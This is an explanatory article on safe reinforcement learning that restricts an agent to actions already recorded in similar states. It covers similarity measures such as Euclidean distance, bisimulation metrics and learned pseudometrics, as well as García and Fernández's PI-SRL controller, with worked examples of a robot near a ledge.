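# Restricting a learning system to actions already used in similar situations

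## What the restriction is and the terms it needs

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a system learns what to do by trying actions and receiving a numerical score for the results. Some of these actions can do damage. García and Fernández (2014), in *Safe Exploration of State and Action Spaces in Reinforcement Learning*, give the example of a program learning to hover a helicopter. If the program picks some actions at random, it may crash the helicopter repeatedly, because it has to reach a dangerous state before it can label that state as dangerous.

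One way to reduce unexpected failures is to restrict a learning system to actions already recorded in similar situations. An unexpected failure is harm from an action whose effect in that situation nobody had observed. The restriction also reduces adaptivity, the system's ability to find better actions than the recorded ones and to cope when its surroundings change. The size of both effects depends on details that can seem minor, such as which sensor readings the system uses to compare situations.

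### Basic terms

*Reinforcement Learning* (Murphy, 2024) describes the setting as a loop in which an agent (the learning system) chooses an action, the environment responds, and the agent updates its *state*, which is its description of the present situation. The *policy* is the rule by which the agent chooses an action in each state, and the *reward* is the number that scores each step. Learning means searching for the policy with the largest expected total reward. In that total, later rewards often count for less than earlier ones, and a discount factor γ between 0 and 1 sets how much less.

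The usual mathematical model is the *Markov decision process*, which consists of a set of states, a set of actions, a reward function, and the probabilities of moving from one state to another under each action. "Markov" refers to the assumption that these probabilities depend only on the current state and action, not on earlier history. The state must therefore include everything relevant to what happens next. In practice it often does not, which causes problems for the restriction.

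The *Q-value* Q(s, a) is the total future reward the agent can expect if it takes action a in state s and follows its policy from then on. An agent with accurate Q-values only needs to take the action with the highest Q-value in each state. But Q-values are hard to estimate accurately for actions that nobody has tried.

### The rule

The restriction starts from a *record*, a stored set of pairs (sᵢ, aᵢ), each consisting of a past state and the action taken in it. Whatever produced those actions is the *behaviour policy*. It may be a human operator, an older controller or an earlier version of the learner. Two more ingredients are a *similarity measure* d, which gives the distance between two states, and a *similarity threshold* ε, the largest distance at which a recorded state still counts as similar. The *permitted actions* in a state s are then

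A(s) = { aᵢ : d(s, sᵢ) ≤ ε }

and the learner takes whichever of them has the highest Q-value. A state with at least one recorded state inside the threshold is *known*. In an *unknown* state the set A(s) is empty and a *fallback* takes over: the system stops, asks a person for help, or hands control to a *baseline policy*, an existing policy that its owners think safe though not optimal.

Without the threshold, the rule would serve little purpose. *Demystifying Diffusion Policies* (2025) argues that diffusion policies, a type of robot controller that learns from a small number of demonstrations, essentially memorise a lookup table, finding the training image closest to the camera's current image and replaying the action sequence stored with it. A controller shown pictures of cats and dogs still output a sequence from its training data, although those actions had been used in situations nothing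 like the present one. The paper's alternative, the Action Lookup Table, performs the lookup explicitly and flags when the nearest training image is too far away. In the formula, ε sets this limit.

### A robot near a ledge

Suppose a robot stands s metres from a ledge and chooses how many metres to move towards it. Each move earns a reward of −1, and the task ends once the robot is within 2 m of the ledge. An operator has driven the robot there once, starting at 10 m, with moves of 4 m, 3 m and 1 m. The record holds the state-action pairs (10, 4), (6, 3) and (3, 1). The distance between two states is their difference in metres, and ε = 1.

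At 5.5 m, the only recorded state within the threshold is 6 m, so the robot can only move 3 m, which leaves it at 2.5 m. There, only the pair (3, 1) applies, and the robot finishes the task by moving one more metre. If a fourth pair, (6, 2), were on record, the robot could move either 3 m or 2 m from 5.5 m and would choose the move with the higher Q-value. It would reach the goal in two moves if it started with 3 m and in three if it started with 2 m. Without discounting, the Q-values are therefore −2 and −3, so the robot would move 3 m.

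At 8 m the restriction permits no moves, because the nearest recorded states, 10 m and 6 m, are both 2 m away. The fallback takes over, even though a move of 3 m or 4 m would do no harm there. Raising the threshold to 2 m would permit moves at 8 m. Raising it to 3 m would also permit a 3 m move when the robot is 3 m from the edge, which would take it to the edge. Only a correct Q-value would then keep the robot from making that move, and the record contains no trial of the move from which to estimate that value.

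The restriction makes the system less adaptive. At 6 m, a single move of 5 m would finish the task with a metre to spare, but the rule excludes it because the operator never made it. Mao, Qu and colleagues (2025), in *Adaptive Neighborhood-Constrained Q Learning for Offline Reinforcement Learning*, describe the same problem in *offline reinforcement learning*, where a system learns a policy from a fixed record with no new trials. They write that methods that use only the recorded actions become too conservative when near-optimal actions are rare in the data. This is common when actions vary continuously, as the length of a move does.

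If a wet floor makes every move carry the robot twice as far, the permitted 3 m move from 5.5 m becomes 6 m and takes the robot over the ledge. The rule has worked as written, but its similarity measure compares only distances to the ledge, so 5.5 m on a wet floor counts as close to 6 m on a dry one. A tighter threshold would not fix this, because even at exactly 6 m, with a perfect match on record, the doubled move ends at the edge. The Markov assumption has failed because the state omits the floor's condition, which affects the next state. If the designers foresee this, they can add the floor's condition to the state and give it enough weight in d that a wet floor counts as an unknown state and triggers the fallback.

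### Used before does not mean safe

The wet floor is one reason an action that was used before may not be safe. Another is that the record leaves out outcomes. A pair such as (6, 3) stores what the operator did but not how it ended. If a careless operator had once driven 7 m from a distance of 6 m, the record would also contain (6, 7), and the rule would allow the system to do the same. Preventing this would require a low enough Q-value or a person to have removed the pair from the record beforehand.

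García and Fernández deal with this by assuming that no known state is an *error state*, meaning one in which control ends with damage to the system or to something else. Their method assigns a risk of 0 to known states and 1 to unknown ones. The assumption is reasonable if the record comes from a baseline policy with a long and clean history, but the method does not prove it. Their definition of a safe policy is also stricter than a check on single actions, because from any known state the policy must lead only to states that are known and free of error. The ledge rule does not guarantee this, since a permitted action can end in an unknown state.

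The restriction relies on the premise that the same action has much the same effect in neighbouring states. *Safe reinforcement learning using risk mapping by similarity* (2019) builds on a version of this premise, the idea that similar states might lead to similar risk. Its algorithm starts from states known to be risky, rather than from actions already used, and estimates the danger of newly discovered states by their resemblance to those risky states. The premise is weak where a small change in state can greatly change the outcome, as beside a ledge, where a few centimetres separate a harmless stop from a fall.

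### Restricting during training and restricting during action

A designer can apply the restriction when the system computes its Q-values, when it acts, or both. These choices protect against different problems.

In offline reinforcement learning the restriction usually enters the computation. Standard Q-learning adjusts Q(s, a) towards a target: the reward r just received plus the discounted value of the best action a′ in the next state s′. With a fixed record, many of those next actions have never been tried. Their Q-values are extrapolations, and taking the maximum favours the ones that happen to be too high. Mao and colleagues write the general remedy as a maximum over a restricted set of actions C(s′), so that the target becomes

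r + γ max Q(s′, a′), with a′ in C(s′)

This keeps bad guesses out of the estimates, but it does not check what the finished policy does afterwards. That policy is typically a neural network, and a network trained on the ledge record will output some number of metres at 8 m, just as it does at 6 m.

Checking each action just before the system takes it closes that gap. *Safe Execution of RL Policies Via Acceleration-Based CBF-QP Constraint Enforcement* (2026), a paper on robots, distinguishes training-time methods from execution-time filters, which alter unsafe commands during deployment. According to the paper, training-time methods give guarantees over the distribution of situations but do not ensure that the system respects its constraints in each particular state. This matters for a robot beside a ledge, which must respect its constraints in that particular state.

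Filtering alone also has a drawback. *Guardian* (2025) argues that masks applied only at run time lead to instability, because the values are learnt without accounting for which actions the system may take. In the ledge example with (6, 2) added to the record, Q-values learnt without the restriction could rate the 2 m move from 5.5 m at −2, based on a second 2 m move from 3.5 m. The filter forbids that second move because 3.5 m is too far from 6 m, so the true value is −3. The 2 m and 3 m moves would then be rated equally, and the robot might take the slower route.

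*A Review On Safe Reinforcement Learning Using Lyapunov and Barrier Functions* (2025), which covers safety methods from control theory, advises designers to combine hard filters at execution with soft shaping during training. When a restriction is based on the record, a *hard* version forbids every action outside the permitted set, while a *soft* one only penalises distance from the record. The advice seems to carry over well to these restrictions, because a large enough reward can outweigh a penalty during training but cannot override a filter.

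When a system learns while it acts, a filter also controls its exploration, which not every safety method aims to do. *A Comprehensive Survey on Safe Reinforcement Learning* (García and Fernández, 2015) defines the field as covering safety during "the learning and/or deployment processes". According to the survey, most methods that build risk into the learner's objective aim to produce a safe final policy and put less emphasis on preventing damage during learning.

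### Where the idea comes from, and its names

The rule draws on several earlier methods, including case-based reasoning, which solves a new problem by retrieving the solution to the most similar old one. García and Fernández took the stored cases and the distance threshold from case-based reasoning and built a controller that reuses the action of the nearest past case. They fill its record by behavioural cloning, a form of imitation learning in which a system copies a demonstrator's actions state by state. They note in their survey that the quality of the demonstrations heavily limits a learner that imitates, and that a learner that explores beyond the demonstrations will meet states for which it has none.

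Work on safe exploration and on learning from limited data arrived at a similar restriction by a different method. The algorithm in *A Cautious Approach to Generalization* (2010) computes a lower bound on the total reward of a sequence of actions, using known limits on how sharply the environment can vary between neighbouring points, and picks the sequence with the highest bound. It has no explicit list of permitted actions, but it avoids regions where the data are too sparse to generalise safely.

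The most similar idea in AI alignment, the study of how to make AI systems act as their operators intend, is that of *conservative concepts*. In *Alignment for Advanced Machine Learning Systems*, Taylor, Yudkowsky and colleagues (2016) imagine a system that has to make a screwdriver after seeing 10,000 examples of screwdrivers and 10,000 of other things. The simplest concept that fits the examples may include absurdly tiny screwdrivers. The narrowest includes only the 10,000 original screwdrivers, so the system could make nothing new. They want a concept between the two, but concede that it is unclear what would count as a reasonable one. Setting the threshold ε involves the same choice, expressed as a number.

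*Conservative concept boundary*, a page on the explanatory website Arbital, extends the proposal from objects to plans. A system asked for a burrito should buy ingredients and cook them, because that resembles how people usually make burritos, and should not design nanomachinery to make one. If an unusual step looks better on other grounds, the system can flag it for the user to check. The page does not equate normal with safe, and it warns that strong optimisation may find a dangerous instance among the things a conservative concept allows. The same objection applies to the ledge rule, which takes the permitted action with the highest Q-value and can therefore choose the wrong action if the Q-values contain errors.

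With so many ancestors, the restriction has no single agreed name. Mao and colleagues sort the offline methods into four kinds:

- A *sample constraint* allows only the actions recorded for a given state.
- A *neighbourhood constraint* also allows actions close to those.
- A *support constraint* allows any action to which the behaviour policy gives more than negligible probability.
- A *density constraint* keeps the learner's whole distribution of actions close to that of the behaviour policy.

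*Policy Regularization with Dataset Constraint for Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2023) introduces the term "dataset constraint" for a soft restriction that pulls the policy towards the nearest recorded state-action pair.

The labels do not show whether the state or the action may vary. The ledge rule requires exactly the recorded action but lets the state differ slightly, whereas a neighbourhood constraint keeps the recorded state and lets the action differ. With a radius of half a metre, the robot at 6 m could move any distance from 2.5 m to 3.5 m, including distances that no operator ever used. Constrained Markov decision processes, the more usual framework in safe reinforcement learning, limit expected costs and do not require an action to have any precedent.

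## How similarity between situations is measured

The robot near the ledge had one reading to compare, its distance from the ledge. Most systems receive many readings at once, so a designer has to choose how to combine the differences between two sets of readings into a single number. That choice determines which recorded actions the system may copy, so a poor one can cause an accident even if every recorded action was harmless when the operator took it.

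### Euclidean distance

The simplest measure treats each state as a point in space and takes the length of the straight line between two points. For states s and t with n readings each,

d(s, t) = √[(s₁ − t₁)² + … + (sₙ − tₙ)²]

García and Fernández use this measure. They note that it is useful when the value of a state, meaning the total reward the agent can expect from there, changes smoothly across the state space. They also concede that there are many problems it does not suit. They tested their method only on tasks where the measure had already worked for other researchers, such as balancing a pole and hovering a helicopter.

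One weakness is that the result depends on the units. Suppose the ledge robot also measures its speed, and is now 5 m from the ledge and moving at 1.3 m/s. The record holds two states, A and B.

| Recorded state | Distance to ledge | Speed | Distance from present state, ledge in metres | Distance from present state, ledge in centimetres |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 5.6 m | 1.3 m/s | 0.6 | 60 |
| B | 5.0 m | 0.5 m/s | 0.8 | 0.8 |

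When the ledge sensor reports in metres, A is nearer. If an engineer switches the sensor to centimetres but leaves the speed in metres per second, B becomes the nearest state. The robot then copies an action that the operator chose when the robot was moving at less than half its current speed.

The usual remedy is to divide each reading by its spread in the record. This removes the effect of the units, but a reading's weight then depends on how much it varied, regardless of how much it matters for safety. If the operator always drove at nearly the same speed, small differences in speed will count for a lot. If the operator drove only on dry floors, the spread of a wetness reading is zero and the division is undefined. A measure that compares whole state-action pairs also needs a weight that sets how much the state counts relative to the action.

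Straight-line distance can mislead even when the units are sensible. *Offline Reinforcement Learning with Pseudometric Learning* (Dadashi, Rezaeifar and colleagues, 2021) gives the example of a maze, where two points on either side of a wall are close together but an agent may have to travel a long way between them. A better measure for the maze is the number of steps from one point to the other.

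### Clusters of states

Instead of measuring distances at each step, a designer can sort states into clusters beforehand and treat all the states in a cluster as similar. If c(s) is the cluster that contains s, the permitted actions become

A(s) = { aᵢ : c(sᵢ) = c(s) }

Clustering pools many recorded uses of an action, which is one reason to group patients in medical applications. It works poorly near cluster boundaries. Suppose one cluster covers distances above 3 m and up to 6 m from the ledge, and the next covers those above 6 m and up to 9 m. The robot may then copy the operator's 3 m move, recorded at 6 m, when it is at 3.1 m, and would end 10 cm from the edge. At 6.1 m, only 10 cm from the recorded state, the robot has no permitted action.

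Clusters would be better if they grouped states by what happens in them. This is the idea behind *bisimulation*, which computer scientists first developed to compare processes that run at the same time.

### Bisimulation

Two states are bisimilar if every action earns the same reward in both and leads, with the same probabilities, to states that are themselves bisimilar. An agent loses nothing by treating such states as one. But *Metrics for Finite Markov Decision Processes* (Ferns, Panangaden and Precup, 2012; first presented in 2004) argues that this definition is too strict to be practical. Suppose that states s and t give no reward, and each leads either to a rewarding state v or to a worthless state u. If s leads to v with probability 0.50 and t does so with probability 0.51, s and t are not bisimilar, although the difference hardly matters. Designers usually estimate such probabilities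 from data, so exact matches are rare.

Ferns and her co-authors replace the yes-or-no test with a distance, the *bisimulation metric*. In a form that many later papers use, it is

d(s, t) = max over actions a of [ |r(s, a) − r(t, a)| + γ W(P(s, a), P(t, a)) ]

Here r is the reward, γ the discount factor and P(s, a) the set of probabilities for the next state. To turn one set of probabilities into another, probability has to be moved between states. W, the Wasserstein or Kantorovich distance, is the smallest possible total of each amount moved multiplied by the distance d it moves. In the example, 0.01 of the probability has to move between u and v, so s and t are only 0.01 × γ × d(u, v) apart. Since d appears on both sides of the equation, a program starts with all distances at zero and applies the formula repeatedly until they settle. The computation required by the paper's method grows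 with roughly the fourth power of the number of states, which rules out an exact calculation for large problems.

In exchange, the metric provides a limit that Euclidean distance lacks, restated in *MICo* (2021): the highest total reward obtainable from two states differs by at most the distance between them. Because the formula takes the maximum over actions, the same limit holds for each action's Q-value under the best policy, so the metric suits a rule that copies actions between states. *Recursive Semantic Divergence for LLM Agent Consistency* (2026), which applies the idea to language-model agents, stresses that states close under the metric lead to similar rewards and futures however different they look.

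The metric's main drawback for safety is that it depends on the reward. Suppose the ledge robot can move 2 m or 3 m, and a fall ends the task with no penalty beyond the usual −1. From 4 m, either move finishes the task. From 2.5 m, a 2 m move finishes the task, but a 3 m move takes the robot over the ledge. All these moves earn −1 and end the task, so the bisimulation distance between the two states is 0, and a 3 m move recorded at 4 m is permitted at 2.5 m. Euclidean distance with a threshold of 1 m would have blocked it. If the designers set the reward for a fall at −100, the bisimulation distance rises to 99 and the move is no longer permitted.

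*Learning to Perceive the World Through Control* (2026) also found in experiments that representations learnt by bisimulation mainly captured the features that affect the reward. Lesy, Troch and colleagues try to correct for this by building safety costs into a bisimulation method, and report that it outperforms existing safe methods when colours and backgrounds keep changing. However, Cen, Yao and colleagues (2024) point out in *Feasibility Consistent Representation Learning for Safe Reinforcement Learning* that safety signals are sparse, which typically makes them harder to estimate than rewards.

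Many practical methods drop the maximum over actions and compare only what the current policy does in each state. This takes less computation, but it can merge states that call for different actions. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting Bisimulation Metric for Robust Representations in Reinforcement Learning*, give an example with two states. The policy chooses between actions a₀ and a₁ with equal probability in the first state, and between a₀ and a₂ with equal probability in the second. Action a₀ earns 0 and the others earn 1. The average reward is ½ in both states and the policy-based distance is 0, so a rule based on that distance would allow a₁ in the second state, where the policy never takes it.

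The remedy is to compare rewards for each pairing of actions and then average the differences. In two of the four equally likely pairings, the rewards differ by 1, so the reward gap becomes ½. However, comparing the first state with itself also gives ½, so a tight threshold on this measure could reject an exact match.

*A Theoretical Analysis of State Similarity Between Markov Decision Processes* (Tao, Xu and You, 2025) extends the metric to cases where the record comes from one environment and the system acts in another, such as a simulator and a real robot. It defines a distance between states of different environments and proves limits on how much can go wrong when a policy moves from one to the other. These limits are tighter than those the standard metric gives.

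### Distances learned from the record

Since exact bisimulation distances are out of reach for large problems, researchers train neural networks to approximate them. The network, φ, turns each state into a short list of numbers. As *Task-Aware Exploration via a Predictive Bisimulation Metric* (2026) describes the usual method, training reduces the average of

( ‖φ(s) − φ(t)‖ − d(s, t) )²

over many pairs of states, so that ordinary distance between the lists comes to match bisimulation distance between the states.

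Dadashi and colleagues adapted this approach to a fixed record. They learn a distance between state-action pairs, defined by

d(s₁, a₁; s₂, a₂) = |r₁ − r₂| + γ × average over a′ of d(s₁′, a′; s₂′, a′)

where s₁′ and s₂′ are the next states and a′ is an action picked uniformly at random. They call it a *pseudometric*, because two different pairs can be at distance 0. For the ledge robot, a 3 m move from 6 m and a 3 m move from 5.5 m earn the same reward and leave the robot at 3 m and 2.5 m. If every further move is at least 1 m long and a fall carries no penalty, any next move ends the task at the same cost, and the two pairs are 0 apart.

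The average over random actions is easier to estimate than a maximum, and the paper argues that a maximum can be too pessimistic, but some pessimism is useful for safety. If one in a hundred next actions is disastrous in one state and harmless in the other, and the rewards differ by 99, a maximum adds 99γ to the distance, while the average adds only 0.99γ.

Their method, PLOFF, is a soft restriction. For each action under consideration, it finds the nearest recorded pair and gives a bonus that shrinks as the distance grows. They tested it on simulated walking robots and on a simulated hand that opens doors, hammers nails and handles other objects. They compared it with two variants, one using plain Euclidean distance and one without the bonus, and with CQL, a leading method that lowers the Q-values of untried actions. The scores below are averages on a scale where a random policy scores about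 0 and an expert about 100.

| Method | Walking tasks | Hand tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Learned distance | 48.0 | 45.0 |
| Euclidean distance | 47.0 | 43.2 |
| CQL | 52.3 | 40.3 |
| No bonus | 7.3 | −0.6 |

Almost all of the benefit came from staying near the recorded data, whichever distance was used. The learned distance added only one or two points, less than the typical variation between runs. It did clearly better on one task, moving a ball with expert data (107.0 against 77.3), and worse on another, a hopping robot with mixed data (33.5 against 48.2). The data from these robots are joint positions and speeds, for which Euclidean distance works fairly well. Dadashi and colleagues expect Euclidean distance to do poorly on camera images but did not test this.

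The paper also notes that its mathematics holds only for deterministic environments, where an action always has the same result in the same state, and that the method tends to treat different states as the same when rewards are rare. In a small grid world with a single rewarded square, the method did not distinguish between the squares far from that reward.

*Understanding and Addressing the Pitfalls of Bisimulation-based Representations in Offline Reinforcement Learning* (Zang, Li and colleagues, 2023) traces a further problem with fixed records to missing transitions. Suppose two recorded states earn the same reward, but the record does not show what happened after their successors. With γ = 0.9, the network can put the two states 9 apart and their successors 10 apart. This satisfies the equation, because the reward difference of 0 plus 0.9 × 10 equals 9, so the training error is zero even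 if the true distance is 0. Setting both distances to 0 also satisfies the equation, even if one of the unseen paths ends in a crash. Zang and colleagues reduce the problem by changing the training objective and rescaling the rewards, which improved results on two benchmarks, but neither change can supply the missing outcomes.

Learned distances can also fail for all states at once. *A Survey of State Representation Learning for Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2025) notes that one widely used method is prone to "embedding explosions/collapses". In a collapse, all states end up close together, so every state counts as known and the restriction forbids hardly anything. In an explosion, nearly every state counts as unknown and triggers the fallback. *Towards Robust Bisimulation Metric Learning* (Kemertas and Aumentado-Armstrong, 2021) proposes remedies that include capping the size of the network's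 outputs.

The largest recent test casts doubt on how much learned metrics contribute. In *Understanding Behavioral Metric Learning*, Luo, Ni and colleagues (2025) compared five methods across 370 combinations of task and noise. Besides reward, they measured how well each network ignores irrelevant noise, by checking whether two noisy views of the same state lie closer together than views of different states. Networks trained only to match a metric did worse on this measure than networks trained to predict their own next output, and adding the metric to that prediction task generally did not improve results. Rescaling the network's outputs, a standard step, mattered more. On one hard task, it raised the score of DeepMDP, a method with no learned metric, from 168 to 926 out of 1,000, slightly above the best metric-based method.

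A system can earn a high reward even when its distances between situations are poor. This suggests that designers should measure the quality of the distances directly if a restriction relies on a distance threshold.

### Similarity by shared conditions

Some problems describe a state as a list of facts, such as "the truck is at A" and "the package is at B". Stern and Juba (2017), in *Efficient, Safe, and Probably Approximately Complete Learning of Action Models*, use a rule for such problems that involves no distance. For each action a, they take all the recorded states s₁, …, sₖ in which the agent used it and keep only the facts common to all of them:

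F(a) = s₁ ∩ s₂ ∩ … ∩ sₖ

The system may use a only in a state where every fact in F(a) holds.

One example has a truck, a package and three places, A, B and C. If the record contains a single drive from A to B, made while the package was at B, the rule allows that drive only when the truck is at A and the package is at B. If a second recorded drive from A to B began with the package at C, the two drives have only the truck's starting place in common, so the rule requires only that the truck be at A. It then also allows the drive with the package on board, although the record contains no such trip. By contrast, picking up the package at B always requires both the truck and the package to be at B, so those two conditions remain however many pickups the record contains.

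The rule generalises by eliminating conditions that do not matter. Two uses of an action in very different states are more informative than two in nearly identical states, because they eliminate more of these conditions.

Stern and Juba give these conditions, together with each action's observed effects, to an ordinary planning program. They prove that any plan it finds will work in the real environment. An action's true conditions must have held every time it succeeded, so they are always among the common facts. Hidden effects don't make a plan fail either. Suppose that driving also shuts the truck's rear door, but the door was already shut before every recorded drive. "Door shut" is then a common fact, so the system will only drive when the door is already shut, and the hidden effect changes nothing.

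This guarantee holds for a record of any size. With little data the planner simply fails to find plans, and with an empty record it can do nothing. The number of examples determines how often it succeeds. To solve all but a fraction f of solvable problems, with probability at least 1 − δ, it is enough to have

m ≥ (2 ln D × |A| / f) × (|X| + log₂(2|A| / δ))

recorded runs, where |A| is the number of actions, |X| the number of variables and D the largest number of values a variable can take. The new problems must come from the same distribution as the recorded ones. In the truck example there are 12 actions (six drives, three pickups and three unloadings) and two variables with at most four values. For f = 0.1 and δ = 0.05 the formula gives about 3,630 runs. This is a worst-case figure, and far fewer would usually do for such a small problem. Its growth is modest, since doubling the number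 of actions slightly more than doubles the requirement.

The proof relies on the strong assumptions that each action has fixed effects, the record contains only successful runs, and the system observes every relevant fact. A plan counts as "safe" here if it reaches its goal, even if it breaks something on the way. Continuous readings must first be converted into facts, because 5.5 m and 6 m share no fact until someone defines one, such as "more than 5 m from the ledge".

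Later work relaxes the requirement for full observation. *Neurosymbolic Action Model Learning under Partial Observability* (2026) presents a method that learns the conditions and effects of actions from observations with some regions masked, and reports that it works well despite the masking. But the paper measures success by whether the most probable role for each fact is correct, a weaker standard than proving that no plan will fail.

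### Similarity to known dangers

All of these measures compare a new state with states in which someone has already acted, whereas *Safe reinforcement learning using risk mapping by similarity* compares it with known dangerous states. Its algorithm adjusts the learner's reward according to the new state's estimated risk, so the restriction is soft. The algorithm is designed for environments with discrete states.

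A simple rule of this kind would estimate a new state's risk by multiplying the risk of the nearest dangerous state by 1 − d/2, with a minimum of 0, where d is the distance between the two states in metres. If standing 0.5 m from the ledge has a known risk of 1, the rule gives a new state 1 m from the ledge a risk of 0.75 and one 3 m from the ledge a risk of 0.

This approach is much more permissive than a restriction to recorded actions, and therefore less cautious, because it allows unfamiliar states unless they resemble a known danger. A robot that has only learnt about ledges gets no warning about a staircase if its similarity measure places the two far apart, whereas a restriction to recorded actions would treat the staircase as unknown and trigger the fallback. Someone also has to identify the first dangerous states, from experience or prior knowledge.

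### The smoothness assumption and where it fails

Apart from the rule of shared conditions, all these methods assume that small differences between states have small consequences. Mathematicians call the precise version *Lipschitz continuity*. For Q-values it says that there is a fixed number L such that

|Q(s, a) − Q(t, a)| ≤ L × d(s, t)

If an action's value changes by at most 5 per metre of distance between states (L = 5) and the threshold is 1 m, the value of a copied action can differ by at most 5 from its value in the recorded state. The bisimulation metric is designed to guarantee such a limit, with L = 1, but the system may not have learnt the metric correctly. The rule of shared conditions relies on a related assumption, that facts outside the common set do not affect what an action does.

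Mao and colleagues derive a similar limit for actions. In an idealised model of neural networks, the Q-value that the network assigns to an untried action stays close to that of a nearby recorded action, which keeps the estimate from becoming extreme. The limit applies only to the estimate, so the action's true result may still be quite different.

Physical thresholds can make Q-values jump between nearby states. A 3 m move that starts 3.1 m from an edge leaves the robot just short of it, but the same move from 2.9 m takes the robot over. If a fall earns −100 and a normal move −1, the Q-values of the two moves differ by 99 across a gap of 20 cm, so L must be at least 495 per metre. Closer pairs of states on either side of the threshold require still larger values, so no fixed L is large enough. Physical contact causes similar jumps, as when a gripper either touches a glass or misses it. *State-wise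 safe reinforcement learning with pixel observations* (Zhan, Wang and colleagues, 2024) lists contact-rich and non-smooth dynamics among the conditions that make safe exploration especially difficult.

**Unmeasured variables.** A distance measure cannot reflect a difference that the state leaves out, such as the wet floor in the ledge example. Designers can recover some of the missing information by including recent history. Zhang and colleagues, for instance, approximate the full state by stacking several camera frames, which can show speed as well as position. But recent history may not reveal a wet floor until the robot slips. The newer theory does not solve this problem. *BIFROST* (2026), a paper on moving robot policies from simulation to reality, notes that methods for comparing states across environments still assume direct access to the underlying state.

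When observations are high-dimensional, as images are, irrelevant readings can outweigh the relevant ones in the measured distance. In one setting, Luo and colleagues add 32 random readings, each with a standard deviation of 1, to those of a simulated robot. Two observations of the same posture then lie about 8 apart in Euclidean distance, the square root of 2 × 32. If the posture also differs by 1, the distance rises only to about 8.06. A threshold low enough to separate the postures would reject nearly every true match. A camera image has thousands of readings, most of which may show background. Learned measures are supposed to filter out the background, but every method Luo and colleagues tested struggled when the backgrounds were still images that had not appeared in training.

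**Tampering.** An attacker who can alter the observations can make an unknown state look known. With Euclidean distance and few readings, a designer can calculate how much protection the threshold gives. The ledge robot's 3 m move was recorded 6 m from the ledge and the threshold is 1 m, so the robot makes that move only when its reading is at least 5 m. The move is fatal only from less than 3 m, so the attacker must make the reading wrong by more than 2 m. With images and a neural network, the designer has no such simple calculation, and changes too small for a person to notice can greatly alter the network's output. Dadashi and colleagues showed that their learned distance grows as they add more random noise to a state or action, but an attacker would choose the noise to keep the distance small.

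Altering the record can take even less effort. Under the basic rule, a single forged pair can do as much harm as the careless operator's 7 m move. Under the rule of shared conditions, one forged record of a drive across a closed bridge removes "the bridge is open" from the conditions for driving, and a faulty sensor could have the same effect. Deleting genuine entries does less harm under these two rules, because it only reduces the number of permitted actions. In risk mapping, however, deleting a dangerous state also removes the warnings for every state that resembles it.

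## A controller that reuses the action of the nearest past case

PI-SRL (Policy Improvement through Safe Reinforcement Learning), an algorithm García and Fernández first published in 2012, combines a record, a distance, a threshold and a fallback in one working controller. Its first step copies a baseline policy into the record, and its second makes small random changes to the recorded actions and keeps those that appear to help. Only the first step holds the agent strictly to recorded actions. García and Fernández add the second because they assume that the baseline policy is safe but far from optimal, so even a perfect copy would be far from optimal too.

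### The record and the threshold

García and Fernández call the record a case base. Each case holds a state sᵢ, an action aᵢ and a value V(sᵢ), the total reward the agent can expect from that state. They write the similarity threshold as θ. In a known state, which has a risk of 0, the agent copies the action of the nearest case, and in an unknown state, which has a risk of 1, the baseline policy chooses the action.

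In the ledge example, the robot used Q-values to choose among all recorded actions within the threshold. PI-SRL is narrower because it allows only the action from the nearest recorded case. At 3 m from the edge, a threshold of 3 m also allowed the fatal 3 m move, but under PI-SRL the robot would copy the nearest pair, (3, 1), and move 1 m regardless of the Q-values.

To set θ, García and Fernández run the baseline policy and take the average distance between one state and the next. In the ledge example, the operator went from 10 m to 6 m, then to 3 m and 2 m. These steps were 4, 3 and 1 m long, so θ would be about 2.7 m. This calculation is convenient because it needs only a safe run, but it measures how far the agent travels per step, not how close the danger is. If the operator had driven in longer moves, θ would be larger and the threshold looser beside the same ledge.

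The record also has a maximum size, η. To set it, the designer runs the baseline policy several times and counts the states in the first run. For each time step, the designer adds the number of θ-wide intervals that fit between the first run's state and the most distant state that any other run reached at that step. If that most distant state is 3.5θ away, the step adds three cases. In a deterministic environment, every run is the same, so the count from the first run is enough.

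### Cloning the baseline policy

García and Fernández tried to copy a baseline policy for a simulated helicopter by letting it run and storing everything it did. After 100 episodes of 6,000 steps each, they had 600,000 cases, but the copy still crashed continually. They attribute the crashes to small differences between the action stored with the nearest state and the one the baseline policy would have chosen in the helicopter's actual state. These errors add up over an episode and carry the helicopter further from any recorded state, where the nearest action fits even less well.

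PI-SRL starts with an empty record, so at first the baseline policy makes every decision. The program stores a state with the baseline's action only when the state is unknown. In known states, the agent copies the action of the nearest case. If the record grows beyond η, the program deletes the agent's least-used cases. With at most 49,735 cases, about a twelfth of the earlier number, the copy flew without crashing.

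The reason is probably which states the record contains, not its smaller size. A record of everything the baseline policy does contains only the states it visits when it controls the whole flight. In PI-SRL the copy already controls part of each flight, so its errors take the helicopter to states that the baseline policy would not have reached, and the program records how the baseline responds there. García and Fernández did not test these two differences separately.

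They concede that deleting the least-used cases may discard valuable experience of rare situations. The harm is limited as long as the baseline policy is good, because deleting a case usually makes the states around it unknown again, which returns control to that policy.

García and Fernández tested the method on four tasks, and the quality of the copies varied. In car parking the copy was almost perfect, and in pole balancing it scored 9,230 against the baseline's 9,292. In helicopter hovering, where all scores are negative, it scored −85,130 against the baseline's −78,036. In a business simulator its mean profit was 4.02 million euros against 5.24 million. Storing every case worked about as well in car parking and the business simulator. In pole balancing, storing every case scored only 8,055, and most attempts ended with the pole or the cart falling.

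### Changing the stored actions

Before the second step, the program needs a value for each case. It runs the copied policy for many episodes and averages the discounted reward that followed the first visit to each recorded state. Each learning episode then goes as follows:

1. In a known state, the program draws an action from a normal distribution centred on the stored action, with standard deviation σ. In an unknown state the baseline policy acts, without added noise.
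2. At the end, the program compares the episode's total reward with the best so far. If it falls short by more than a margin Θ, set at 5% of the best total, the record stays as it is.
3. For each known state in a good episode, the program computes δ = r + γV(s′) − V(s), where r is the reward and s′ the next state. A positive δ means that the action did better than expected. The new action then replaces the stored one, and V(s) rises by αδ, where the learning rate α is a number between 0 and 1.
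4. The program adds the unknown states from a good episode to the record, together with the baseline's actions and the reward that followed.

García and Fernández call σ the *risk parameter*. With σ = 0 the agent repeats the stored actions exactly. Larger values move its actions further from the stored ones.

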